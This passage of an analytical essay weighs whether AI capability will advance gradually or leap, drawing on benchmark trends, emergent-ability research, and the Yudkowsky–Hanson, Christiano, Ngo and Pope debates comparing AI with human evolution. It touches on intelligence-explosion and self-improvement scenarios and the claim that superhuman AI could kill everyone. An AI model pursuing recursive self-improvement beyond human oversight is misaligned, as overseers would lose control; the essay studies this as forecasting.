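A gradualist can reply that "gradual" means steady, not slow. Epoch's index supports this version. Since September 2024, the best score has risen in a nearly straight line at about 14 points a year. Epoch fitted that line to record-holders released up to June 2026. Extended to 3 September, the line gives 165.3. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra, released that day, scored 166.

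The index looks less steady over a longer period. Between March 2023 and April 2024, the record score rose by only 1.4 points, less than the uncertainty in the scores. It then rose by almost 13 points in the six months to December 2024, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o1. The earlier kind of model had been improving by about 6 points a year, and o1 was about 8 points above that trend. By AI Impacts' method, this is a discontinuity of roughly 16 months, far smaller than the ten-year discontinuities that the group finds rare in technology. The larger change was in the rate of improvement, which more than doubled afterwards.

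The index also has no natural unit. Epoch fixes the scale by giving one 2024 model a score of 130 and one 2025 model a score of 150. Another scale could keep the models in the same order but stretch the gaps at the top, and the straight line would then curve upwards.

Progress on individual tests can be much less gradual. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in a game-like environment without instructions and checks whether it can work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reports a score of 30.2 per cent in July. Astra scored 62.7 per cent less than six months after the launch, so the rise took at least two steps, both of them large.

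The table compares pairs of models on the index and on a single test. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and its scores come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model operates a computer. Index scores differ by about a point between editions.

| Older and newer model | Epoch's index | Single test |
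|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-6 Astra | 155 → 166 | ARC-AGI-3: 0.5% → 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Fable 5 | 150 → 162 | FrontierMath Tier 4: under 10% → 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | 162 → 166 | OSWorld 2.0: 65.7% → 72.6% |

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Fable 5 less than seven months apart. A test went from nearly hopeless to nearly solved over twelve points on the index, a gain that may look modest and orderly.

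Even a single upgrade can look sudden or gradual depending on the test. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that, from Fable 5.1 to its successor, Fable 5.2, scores rose from 27.6 to 64.9 per cent on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot and from 56.3 to 69.9 per cent on a programming test. Composite measures disagree as well. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that Astra is four points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on Epoch's index, but that the two perform about equally on the index from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company.

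A model's score also depends on how the test is set up. Astra received a second ARC-AGI-3 score, 99.9 per cent, on the same day as the first. According to Business Standard, the higher score came from a custom setup that let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The standard setup discards that reasoning after every move so that companies' models can be compared fairly. In the custom setup, Astra needed fewer moves than people on 96 per cent of the levels. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't treat even this result as proof of AGI, because the puzzles are closed worlds with fixed rules.

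This limits how useful a steady index is to forecasters. Epoch's trend line would have predicted Astra's overall score very well, but not that a model could soon solve ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. People often need warning about specific abilities like this.

### How small improvements produce a jump

Steady improvement on the individual steps of a task can produce sudden improvement on the whole task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, any mistake ruins the whole task, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* will complete the task with probability *p*^20.

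| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | practically zero |
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

When a model's reliability on single steps rises from 90 to 99 per cent, tests of single steps show a gain of only a tenth, but tests of the whole task can show a model that usually failed now usually succeeding. On a task of 100 steps, the same improvement raises the chance of success from almost zero to better than one in three.

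But a rise from 90 to 99 per cent is also a tenfold fall in the error rate, which few engineers would call small. If the error rate halved every six months, this fall would take about 20 months. The rate of improvement would be constant, but the ability to do the long task would still seem to appear suddenly.

Mistakes in real tasks are often less damaging than this arithmetic implies, because a model that detects a mistake can often fix it. Learning to correct mistakes could also produce a jump in reliability on the whole task, even if the model made them just as often. The same arithmetic may apply to stone tools. If one bad blow can ruin a core, a modest gain in reliability would make much longer toolmaking sequences feasible, so the late rise in their length would not require an equally late rise in ability.

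*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes a more general version of the effect. A model's underlying score rises smoothly as the model gets larger, but the test result shows only whether that score is above a pass mark. Models therefore fail the test at every size until the score crosses the mark, and pass at every larger size. Many benchmarks have such a pass mark because they count an answer as either right or wrong.

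### Emergent abilities

AI researchers argued over this effect in 2022 and 2023. Wei and colleagues had noticed that language models seemed to acquire some abilities suddenly as they grew. *Emergence* (2025) quotes their definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They typically gave a model a few worked examples and asked it to continue. Small models did no better than chance, but models beyond a certain size scored well above it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialised programming among the emergent abilities.

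Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If a sum has a five-digit answer and only an exact match counts, a model that gets four digits right scores the same as one that gets none. When they replotted the results with measures that give partial credit, they found mostly smooth curves. They did not rule out some genuine discontinuities, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes.

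Later work has found some jumps that do not come from the scoring. Du and colleagues (computer scientists, not the team that studied hominin brains) compared models by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They found that certain abilities appear once the loss falls below a threshold, and that this threshold remains under smoother scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses this result alongside one from Lu and colleagues, who doubt that the abilities are new and attribute them to a mixture of memory, knowledge of language and the use of examples in the prompt.

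*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* looked for sudden changes during the training of small models. It tracked several continuous measures, including word length and the range of vocabulary in the models' output, and found that they shifted abruptly at the same point. A pass/fail threshold can't explain the shift, because none of the measures has one. The results don't show whether the largest models reorganise themselves in the same way.

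The broadest evidence favours the gradualist. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a statistical analysis of 1,186 models on six common benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the sharp transition that Wei and colleagues had described. But a benchmark score averages over many questions, so it would still rise smoothly if models acquired each skill suddenly but different skills at different sizes. Average hominin brain size also rises smoothly when it is measured over intervals long enough to hide bursts of growth.

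The survey also describes research that attributes some apparent jumps to chance. Training starts from random numbers, and when researchers trained the same model repeatedly from different ones, it tended either to acquire the ability or not, with little in between. A laboratory usually trains only one large model of each size, so it would see a sudden breakthrough at whatever size its own model first acquired the ability. Another laboratory using the same method could see the breakthrough at a different size.

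## The argument that machine intelligence will make a sudden leap, as humans did

Language models sometimes jump on a single test, but the leap argument predicts something much larger, a jump in nearly everything that AI can do. Written out, it runs:

1. Human brains have much the same design as chimpanzee brains, and the two lines separated only about seven million years ago.
2. Humans have achieved vastly more than chimpanzees.
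3. So a modest change in brains can produce a vast change in achievement.
4. AI developers will at some point make a similarly modest change.
5. So what AI can achieve will also increase vastly in a short time.

Almost nobody disputes the similarity of the brains or the gap in achievement. Critics say that something other than brains explains most of the gap, or that developers work so differently from natural selection that the history of evolution is a poor guide to AI progress.

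### A cascade of improvements

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the 2008 posts in which Yudkowsky explained the human leap. He proposed that it came from a cascade, in which each improvement made the next more likely, rather than from a single mutation. Perhaps hominins who were good at guessing what others were thinking became better at representing their own thoughts. That may have made language possible, which led to politics, which favored people who could outwit their rivals. Much later, farming led to trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing.

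Natural selection could produce this leap without speeding up, because one easy improvement led to another. In Yudkowsky's phrase, "we fell up the stairs". Such a cascade is compatible with slow growth in brain size. The idea is also hard to test, because almost any order of events would count as a cascade, and Yudkowsky admits that the fossils don't show what came first.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tries to turn the story into a question about returns on investment, namely how much further improvement a mind gets from the effort it puts into improving itself. He illustrates this with a nuclear reactor, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The average number of further splits that each one causes is called k. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1, at a rate that also depends on how long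 each round takes. In the first reactor, in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the neutron count took two minutes to double only because a few of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without the delay, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

If k is below 1 for AI, self-improvement fizzles out. If it is slightly above 1, AI grows much as the world economy does. If it is far above 1 and each round is short, the result is an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky says uranium is only an illustration, and his evidence is human evolution. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, so improvements to hominin minds don't seem to have become much harder to find.

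Brain volumes fit that claim. They grew by about 85 per cent from *Australopithecus afarensis* to *Homo ergaster* and by about 82 per cent from *Homo ergaster* to *Homo sapiens* before farming, and each increase took very roughly 1.7 million years. Natural selection, which has no foresight, produced this growth at a pace that did not depend on how clever the hominins were. But if an AI did AI research, each improvement would speed up the next. Yudkowsky expects such an AI either to stall without outside help or to accelerate.

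However, elapsed time is a poor measure of how hard the improvements were to find. Yudkowsky grants that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over hominin history, which would hide diminishing returns. If Du and colleagues are right that selection favoured larger brains only some of the time, nobody knows how much selection either increase required.

### Did larger brains bring rising returns?

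Yudkowsky also bases an argument on the human brain's energy use, which is about 20 per cent of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19 per cent, and extra thinking brought little benefit, selection should favour a smaller brain, leaving more energy for the rest of the body. Hominin brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky infers that better-organised brains made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases the total amount people use.

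The inference is reasonable, but brain growth has other possible explanations. Better tools and cooking may have made energy easier to get, which could make a larger brain worth having even if its benefits hadn't changed. Selection also favours traits that increase reproduction, whether or not they improve insight. If the main benefit of a larger brain was outwitting neighbours whose brains were also growing, each increase could help individuals reproduce without giving the species much new ability. Yudkowsky separates the effect of brain size on thinking from the effect of thinking on reproduction, and he concedes that the evidence gives hardly any idea of how large the returns were. He also allows that they may have levelled off, which would fit the lack of brain growth since farming began.

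He does not think brain size explains most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. He puts the human brain at four times the size of a chimpanzee's (it is a little over three times by the averages given earlier) and argues that selection could have enlarged it much sooner if size had been enough. The formula from Du and colleagues supports this, since under it steady selection of ordinary strength would triple brain volume in about 1.8 million years. So the organisation of the brain probably changed as well.

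From this, Yudkowsky concludes that large gains in intelligence don't require exponentially more computing power, and that an AI might make them using rented computers. Since 2013, however, developers have both improved their methods and increased the computation used to train leading models by a factor of millions. If a threefold increase in brain size was enough for hominins, AI's recent history doesn't resemble theirs closely enough to support the leap argument.

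Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still compare humans with chimpanzees in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book for general readers. They point out that the two species' brains have the same main parts and suggest that a mind can pass an important threshold without a dramatic change in design. Their main conclusion, that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, doesn't depend on a sudden leap.

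### Hanson's answer

Hanson replied in 2008 that the gap between humans and chimpanzees is so wide because the two species can't exchange genes. Whatever changed in our ancestors' brains could spread only as those ancestors multiplied. Inventions also spread among humans by imitation and conversation, so the first people to have one gained less of a lead. Hanson asked what would stop inventions from spreading the same way among AIs.

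Yudkowsky answered that the important improvements would be to the AI's own design, and that people can't copy such improvements into their own brains. Hanson pointed out that other AIs could copy them. The two were partly arguing about different things, since AI as a whole could make a sudden leap even if no single system got far ahead of the others.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools to improve its own work. The team developed the mouse and working hypertext, but by the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding and broken up. Hanson concluded that a few deep insights are rarely enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community. Yudkowsky objected to the comparison because a mouse does not improve its user's brain.

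Recent events favour Hanson's view that improvements in AI design spread quickly between competitors. OpenAI first showed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which performed about as well on many tests, and explained how it had trained the model.

In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that research on human uniqueness traces language and cultural evolution to several modest improvements in the brain, with no clear difference in its architecture. He would change his mind if someone found an important architectural difference. His view resembles Yudkowsky's cascade in that both men think modest changes in brains came before an enormous change in achievement. Hanson attributes most of that enormous change to what people learned from one another. He expects the same of AI, with progress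 coming from many small innovations. In the same interview, he put human-level AI at least a century away, which now looks much too long, so his account of human history deserves more trust than his estimate of AI's pace.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution hardly selected for it. They had to find food, win mates and avoid leopards, none of which required science. Evolution might therefore have missed a few simple changes that would have made them much better at technology. Christiano accepts that the comparison with chimpanzees would be worrying if evolution had been selecting them mainly for their ability to make technology. Their failure would then suggest that three times the computing power and a little tuning could turn a nearly useless machine into a very powerful one.

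Selection also favors traits only for their immediate benefits. A small gain in teaching ability might have helped a chimpanzee's descendants a thousand generations later, but it would have spread only if it helped the teacher or close relatives at the time. Groups gain far more from shared knowledge than the individual who passes it on does.

Developers, by contrast, want useful machines from the beginning. They sell early versions, measure how well these work and keep whatever improves them. In Christiano's view, an AI at the chimpanzee stage would therefore look nothing like a chimpanzee, because its makers would already have tuned it to be useful. A quantity that people deliberately improve tends to rise smoothly, while one they neglect can jump when they start working on it or when it changes as a side effect.

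Epoch's index has risen fairly steadily, which gives this some support. But an index of benchmarks doesn't measure usefulness directly, and companies don't optimise for the index itself.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* raises an objection from the mathematics of search. It treats possible designs as points on a landscape, where height represents ability. Evolution can take only small steps, so if our ancestors' ability jumped, the landscape has cliffs, where a small change in design produces a large gain in ability. A developer looking for the steepest way up should be more likely to find a cliff than an animal population moving across the landscape for other reasons, so direct selection for ability might produce more jumps, not fewer.

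A comment below the essay defends Christiano by arguing that selection may scarcely have favoured general intelligence until hominins appeared. Once it did, intelligence could have risen quickly but without a sudden jump, and the slow progress before then would show only that selection had barely favoured it. The evidence that hominin brains grew in bursts, with long pauses, fits this reading, although it fits others too. If the commenter is right, human evolution provides little evidence about whether AI will leap ahead or progress smoothly, so the leap argument fails.

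### What developers might miss

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied to Christiano in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He divided Christiano's argument into two claims. He thought it roughly 50 per cent likely that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and roughly 30 per cent likely that people will keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to AI. If both claims have to hold and are independent, the argument has about a 15 per cent chance of working. However, Ngo considered the whole discussion speculative and thought it covered only a few of the relevant factors.

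The claim about chimpanzees supports both sides of the argument. If a simple change would have transformed them, natural selection was not favoring the abilities that change would have produced, as Christiano says. But it would also follow that simple changes can have huge effects on minds, and developers might come across one.

Ngo thinks AI developers could overlook an important idea, partly because they have done so before. AI researchers largely neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems, for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in 1969. Anyone watching chimpanzees before humans existed would probably not have guessed how valuable cultural learning could be. Developers also understand their machines less well than other engineers understand theirs, because an automatic training process sets most of the details.

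Cheaper computing could make such an oversight matter more. If new ideas and computing power can substitute for each other, steady growth in computing smooths over the gaps between ideas. But if they multiply each other's effects, an idea that arrives ten years late will run on much larger computers and produce a bigger jump. Ngo suspects that AI has moved from the first situation to the second, so AI Impacts' finding that large discontinuities are rare in technology does not reassure him much. He would rather look at fields where a vital input was quickly getting cheaper, such as those that depend on DNA sequencing.

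Developers may also fail to select for what they want. They train models on tasks that are easy to score and hope the resulting skills carry over to other work. General usefulness would then be partly a side effect of training, as technology was of natural selection. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* makes the same point. GPT-6.2 Astra reportedly has trouble working out what users want, which is the sort of result one would expect from such training.

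Still, comparing how often developers and natural selection miss something does not fully answer Christiano, because his argument depends more on what each process rewards than on how well it searches. A clumsy developer who throws away useless models is still selecting for usefulness. Ngo also notes that people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities. A machine that can do only half of a job may therefore be worth buying, while an animal that could do only half of what it needed to survive would die.

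Christiano and Ngo's disagreement shows in a thought experiment where breeders spend thousands of generations selecting the monkeys that make the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano's argument implies that these monkeys would advance much more evenly than our ancestors did, while Ngo leans slightly towards thinking that their progress would look fairly similar to ours. Nobody can run the experiment, but reasoning models offer a small real example. Training a model to reason by rewarding correct answers is easy to describe, yet developers made little use of it before o1. Ngo was right that developers can be slow to adopt a powerful change, though o1's jump on Epoch's index was tiny compared with the leap from apes to humans capable of spaceflight.

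### How much of the human leap was cultural?

Ngo considers three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture and gives each a probability. Culture may be of little use to them without other human-like abilities (40 per cent), selection may not favour it directly (45 per cent), or it may be too complex for them to evolve (15 per cent). The first explanation would support the leap argument, because culture would then become valuable quite suddenly as other abilities improved.

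The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that culture explains most of what sets humans apart. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861. They tried to live on nardoo, a fern that local people ate, but did not prepare it as the locals did, and they starved or were poisoned. They had the same kind of brain as the locals but lacked the knowledge the locals had built up over many generations.

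Comparisons with apes give Henrich some support. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a long series of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks involving space, quantity and cause, but about twice as well on social tasks such as learning from a demonstration. Children that young still have years of development ahead, so the result doesn't show that adults reason no better than apes.

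Culture can't be the whole explanation, because apes do not acquire human culture even when people expose them to it. In 1931, Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son. Gua learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never to speak. Something in the brain has to change before culture can have its effect. Henrich thinks brains and culture drove each other's development, because useful knowledge favoured individuals whose brains were good at learning it, and their descendants could then accumulate more.

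Yudkowsky compares explaining humanity's success to dividing a portfolio's return between stocks and bonds. The more one credits to numbers and writing, the less is left for brains. If the ability to accumulate knowledge was a threshold that can be crossed only once, AI cannot gain from crossing it again. Vinding makes a similar point about conceptual understanding and cites Hanson, who argues that we already have a rich general understanding of minds, so future machines would not be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish.

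Yudkowsky replies that we may have only just crossed the threshold. Humans pass on knowledge slowly and badly, and he asks what thousands of copies of Einstein could do if each could transfer complete skills to the rest. He raises the objection that going from accumulating no knowledge to accumulating a little might bring far more than going from a little to a lot. But the printing press improved communication long after people had language and writing, and enormous gains followed. Yudkowsky is willing to believe that hominins crossed important thresholds, but he doubts that such a young species has crossed them all.

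### A simple model of retained knowledge

A small improvement in passing on knowledge can have a very large effect. The following model is purely illustrative, and its numbers don't come from any real society. Each generation keeps a fraction r of the knowledge it inherits and adds a fixed amount i:

next stock = r × present stock + i

The stock stops growing when each generation forgets as much as it adds, which happens at i/(1 − r).

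| Fraction kept (r) | Stock settles at | Generations to get halfway from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2i | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10i | 7 |
| 0.99 | 100i | 69 |

Raising r from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04i to the final stock, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 50i. If r rose steadily over a million years, almost all of the growth in knowledge would come at the end, even if people became no more inventive. Even the 69 generations in the last row span only about 1,900 years, which is far too short to show up in the dates of early fossils.

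The steepness depends on the measure, as it does with the reliability of AI on long tasks. Someone who tracked the share of knowledge that each generation loses would see no leap. From the first row to the last, that share falls fiftyfold, from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, and the stock of knowledge also grows fiftyfold.

A true threshold appears if knowledge also helps people invent. Suppose each generation adds i plus a fraction g of the existing stock. As long as r + g is below 1, the stock settles at i/(1 − r − g). With r at 0.98 and g at 0.01, that is 100i. If g rises to 0.03, the stock keeps growing, eventually by 1 per cent a generation. Here r + g corresponds to k in the reactor. A change too small for anyone to notice at the time could therefore move a society from stagnation to endless growth.

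### Published models of copying and population size

In more realistic simulations by Lewis and Laland, which Ngo cites, the usefulness of culture rises exponentially with the accuracy of copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, a chain of learners breaks at the tenth link on average, and at 95 per cent it breaks at the twentieth. The jump may be less abrupt for a whole culture, because some skills are much easier to copy than others. As copying improves, a group might begin to retain simple fishing methods first and house-building much later, so its total stock of skills would rise in many small steps. Skills that build on one another would make the rise steeper again.

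Henrich published a model in 2004 that adds population size. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, most people fall short, and a few do better by luck or experiment. The average skill changes in each generation by:

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far the typical copy falls short, β is how much the copies vary, and N is the number of learners. A larger population is more likely to include somebody who improves on the original. If α is seven times β, skill grows only in groups of more than about 620 people. If copying gets slightly easier and α falls to six times β, about 230 people are enough. A group that stayed at 400 people would then go from losing skill to gaining it.

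Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, tested whether the effect of population size holds when the parts of a skill depend on one another. They simulated each skill as a string of elements, where changing one element could alter the value of others. In making stone tools, for example, preparing the striking surface differently can spoil a strike that used to work. They compared groups of 10 and 500 over 100 generations. The larger groups still produced the best individuals, but they no longer had a consistent advantage in building on earlier achievements when skills were complex.

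One reason was that learners chose teachers in proportion to their skill, and in complex tasks the good teachers did not stand out enough. The other was that copying errors did more damage. If each element has a 1 per cent chance of being copied wrongly, a string of 50 elements has a 39.5 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake. Querbes and colleagues therefore doubt that population size alone can explain episodes such as the loss of technology in Tasmania or the rise of art in Europe. Archaeologists would first have to know which kind of complexity was increasing, and their evidence doesn't establish this.

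In all the models, better copying can have steep effects, but the models differ on how much population size matters. None gives a date, although a late rise in copying accuracy would fit the late rise in the complexity of stone tools.

### Pope's bottleneck

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope uses the cultural account against the leap argument. Animals improve through slight genetic changes from one generation to the next and through learning during their lives. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. In most species, nearly all of that learning is lost at death because genes can't carry it.

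Culture allowed what people learned to outlast them. Pope calculates that even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned survived, culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. The figures are very rough, since an update in a brain and a change in a genome aren't the same unit. But even if they are wrong by a factor of a thousand, culture would be a hundred times faster. The leap came from passing on a huge amount of learning that had previously been lost, and brains themselves could have been improving smoothly all along.

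Unlike evolution, AI training changes the model directly, and developers keep the result rather than deleting it after billions of steps and making one small change to the next model's design. New models often start from scratch, but each uses much more computation than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used about a ninth as much as the newest. Recovering everything they learned would therefore help a little, but it would not produce a leap like the one humans made.

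Pope concludes that human evolution is no evidence about AI's progress once we understand why humans leapt and see that the reason is absent from AI. The logic is sound, but it requires confidence in the explanation. Someone who is 70 per cent sure that culture explains the leap should still give the comparison some weight, because there is a 30 per cent chance that the explanation is wrong.

There are reasons not to be much surer than that. Humans seem to have become able to reason about almost anything and to sustain a growing culture at roughly the same time, and learning more from others doesn't by itself explain the reasoning. The feedback Henrich describes between brains and culture might explain it. Individual ability also matters a great deal among people who share a culture, since a few scientists make discoveries that their equally well-read colleagues do not. On the other hand,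 chimpanzees and macaques also learn some useful habits from one another but never made a similar leap, so a small capacity for social learning was clearly not enough.

Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff, which could happen if AI sped up AI research or if a system gathered its own data, for example by running a rapid series of biology experiments. METR's estimate that AI nearly doubled the speed of research at Anthropic suggests that the first process has started. Pope expects both processes to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture and easier to study as they happen. The forecast is based on how AI development works, not on the human past.

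### Machines that keep what they learn

AI does have one bottleneck that resembles the one Pope describes. A language model can work out a great deal during a conversation, but unless somebody saves what it learned, that learning is lost when the conversation ends and never reaches the model's other copies. Saving and sharing it could in principle produce the kind of leap that Pope considers impossible in training.

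GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its reasoning between moves, which shows how much retention can matter within a task. But OpenAI had designed features of the more successful setup, so memory may not account for the whole difference. Remembering one game also doesn't show that a model can accumulate skills from one month to the next.

A model can also gain skill by training on another model's output. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that a medium-sized model solved 47 per cent of the questions in a mathematics competition after practising on problems by itself, but 72.6 per cent when it was trained instead on solutions written by the much larger R1. A human teacher could pass on far less skill in the same time, so the result is a small step towards the Einsteins Yudkowsky imagined.

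The same example supports Pope's side, because it shows that the channel for passing on knowledge is already open. Language models are first trained on a vast amount of human writing, so they inherit much of our culture before anybody uses them. Companies then train new models partly on the output of old ones. OpenAI has let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations since April 2025, although this memory serves only that user and teaches the model nothing it can use with others. Each of these methods widened the channel somewhat, but none gave models access to a billionfold reserve of learning that had previously been wasted.

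The amount of learning that removing a bottleneck would add matters more than whether the bottleneck exists. Suppose a company uses half of its computing power to train models and half to run them for customers. If a model learned as efficiently from its work as from training, keeping all of that learning would double the total. That would be useful, but far smaller than Pope's factor of 100,000. The estimate would be too low if models learned much more efficiently from real work than from training, which is plausible for jobs whose methods nobody has written down.

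## Numerical forecasts drawn from brain growth and evolutionary time

Neither the gradual argument nor the leap argument gives a date for human-level AI or a rate of improvement afterwards. Three researchers have tried to get something more quantitative from biology. Robin Hanson included the growth of animal brains in a forecast of economic growth. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, took the growth of hominin brains relative to their bodies as a hint that AI can scale in more than one way. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, added up the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons to estimate how much it might take to train a machine.

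### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) treats economic history as a handful of growth modes, long periods in which output doubles at a steady pace. The May 2000 version fits this model to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Most of that period has no output records, so the older estimates come from population, on the assumption that people lived close to subsistence. The only two population figures for the period before 10,000 BC are about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. They imply a doubling about every 220,000 years, almost exactly the model's figure for hunters.

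The growth of brains comes before hunting. After animals became common in the fossil record about 550 million years ago, the mass of the largest animal doubled roughly every 70 million years. Brain volume relative to body volume raised to the power 2/3 doubled roughly every 50 million years. The two growth rates add up:

1/50 + (2/3)/70 ≈ 1/34

The largest brain of any animal doubled about every 34 million years, or 16 times in all. Because this measure covers all animals, hominins have little effect on it.

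Hanson combined the economic modes with the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where x and y are the outputs of the old and new modes. If a is 1, the two outputs add. The switch is abrupt when a is large and very slow when a is close to 0. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings in this mode |
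|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brain | 34 million years | – | about 16 (of brain size) |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times | over 9.2 so far |

Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming that its speed-up would resemble one of the three earlier ones. He divided industry's doubling time of 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by each earlier speed-up and got new doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He suggested that computers replacing most human labour might produce such a change.

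Leaving out the brain row barely affects the forecast of speed. It removes the 2.1, but the range is still 1.3 to 2.3.

The date is more sensitive. If industry lasts for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, before Hanson wrote. If it lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did, the date is 2072, the only one of the three that was still in the future. When he counted only the growth of the dominant mode's own term, the economic modes gave 2067 and 2075, and brain growth gave 2120.

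It is unclear what the brain row should measure, since, as Hanson acknowledges, doubling brain volume isn't the same as doubling output. If he had used the brain's diameter, its doubling time would have been three times as long, and the same arithmetic would give an economy that doubles every five days. Gingerich's figure for hominin brains, a doubling every 1.7 million years, would give an economy that doubles about every ten months. The row mainly makes the pattern look more like a law, by adding a third speed-up similar to the other two.

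Changing the formula affects the forecast much more than leaving out the brain data. Hanson also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, which matched the data about as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for the other formula. The sum gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, and only the 0.1 comes from the brain row. The forecast also changed between drafts. In Hanson (1998), *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list post from June of that year, the range was one month to four years. By December 2000, Hanson was writing of a doubling time in days.

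In the preferred model, industry's contribution overtakes the old economy's in 2020. At that point the formula makes growth the average of their rates, or about 5.5 per cent a year, but world output actually grows at just under 3 per cent. Hanson found a similar weakness when he refitted the model to data ending in 1900. It then predicted that output would grow 22-fold by 2000, but it actually grew 37-fold. The plain sum came very close, predicting 35-fold growth.

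He tested the idea against archaeology in a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*. If foraging was one growth mode, there should have been no great revolution 50,000 years ago, and he cites McBrearty and Brooks as evidence that there wasn't. Their work does count against a revolution, but the patchy African record is weaker support for the fairly smooth growth that his model also needs.

Hanson's extrapolation depends mainly on the assumption that speed-ups resemble one another, and two transitions between economies are very little evidence for that. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky likewise sees no strong reason for growth modes to follow a pattern, though he considers the extrapolation a reasonable best guess if they do. It is therefore some evidence that another speed-up could happen, but very weak support for the figure of two weeks.

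### Sutskever's graph

At NeurIPS in Vancouver in December 2024, Sutskever predicted that pre-training as the field knew it would end, because this stage, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text, depends on a limited supply. He showed a graph of brain mass against body mass to suggest that another method could take over. According to *An observation on self play*, most animals on the slide followed one straight line, while the hominids followed a steeper one. Sutskever inferred that nature has more than one scaling law and that AI researchers had so far found only their first.

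The lines on such a graph have the equation:

log(brain) = a + b·log(body)

The intercept a sets the height of the line and b sets its slope. If body mass rises tenfold, brain mass rises by a factor of 10^b. Hanson's calculation uses a b of 2/3, which makes that factor about 4.6, so larger animals have proportionally smaller brains. If b were above 1, the brain's share of body mass would grow with body size.

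AI scaling laws also form a straight line on logarithmic axes, because a model's prediction error falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time training computation doubles. A steeper line would mean more improvement per doubling. The hominin slope measures something quite different, though the resemblance makes the brain graph appealing.

Take two points from the fossil table. *Australopithecus afarensis* had a brain of about 446 cm³, and living people average 1,330. Suppose, purely for illustration, that their bodies weighed 40 and 60 kilograms. Then

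b = log(1,330/446) / log(60/40) ≈ 2.7

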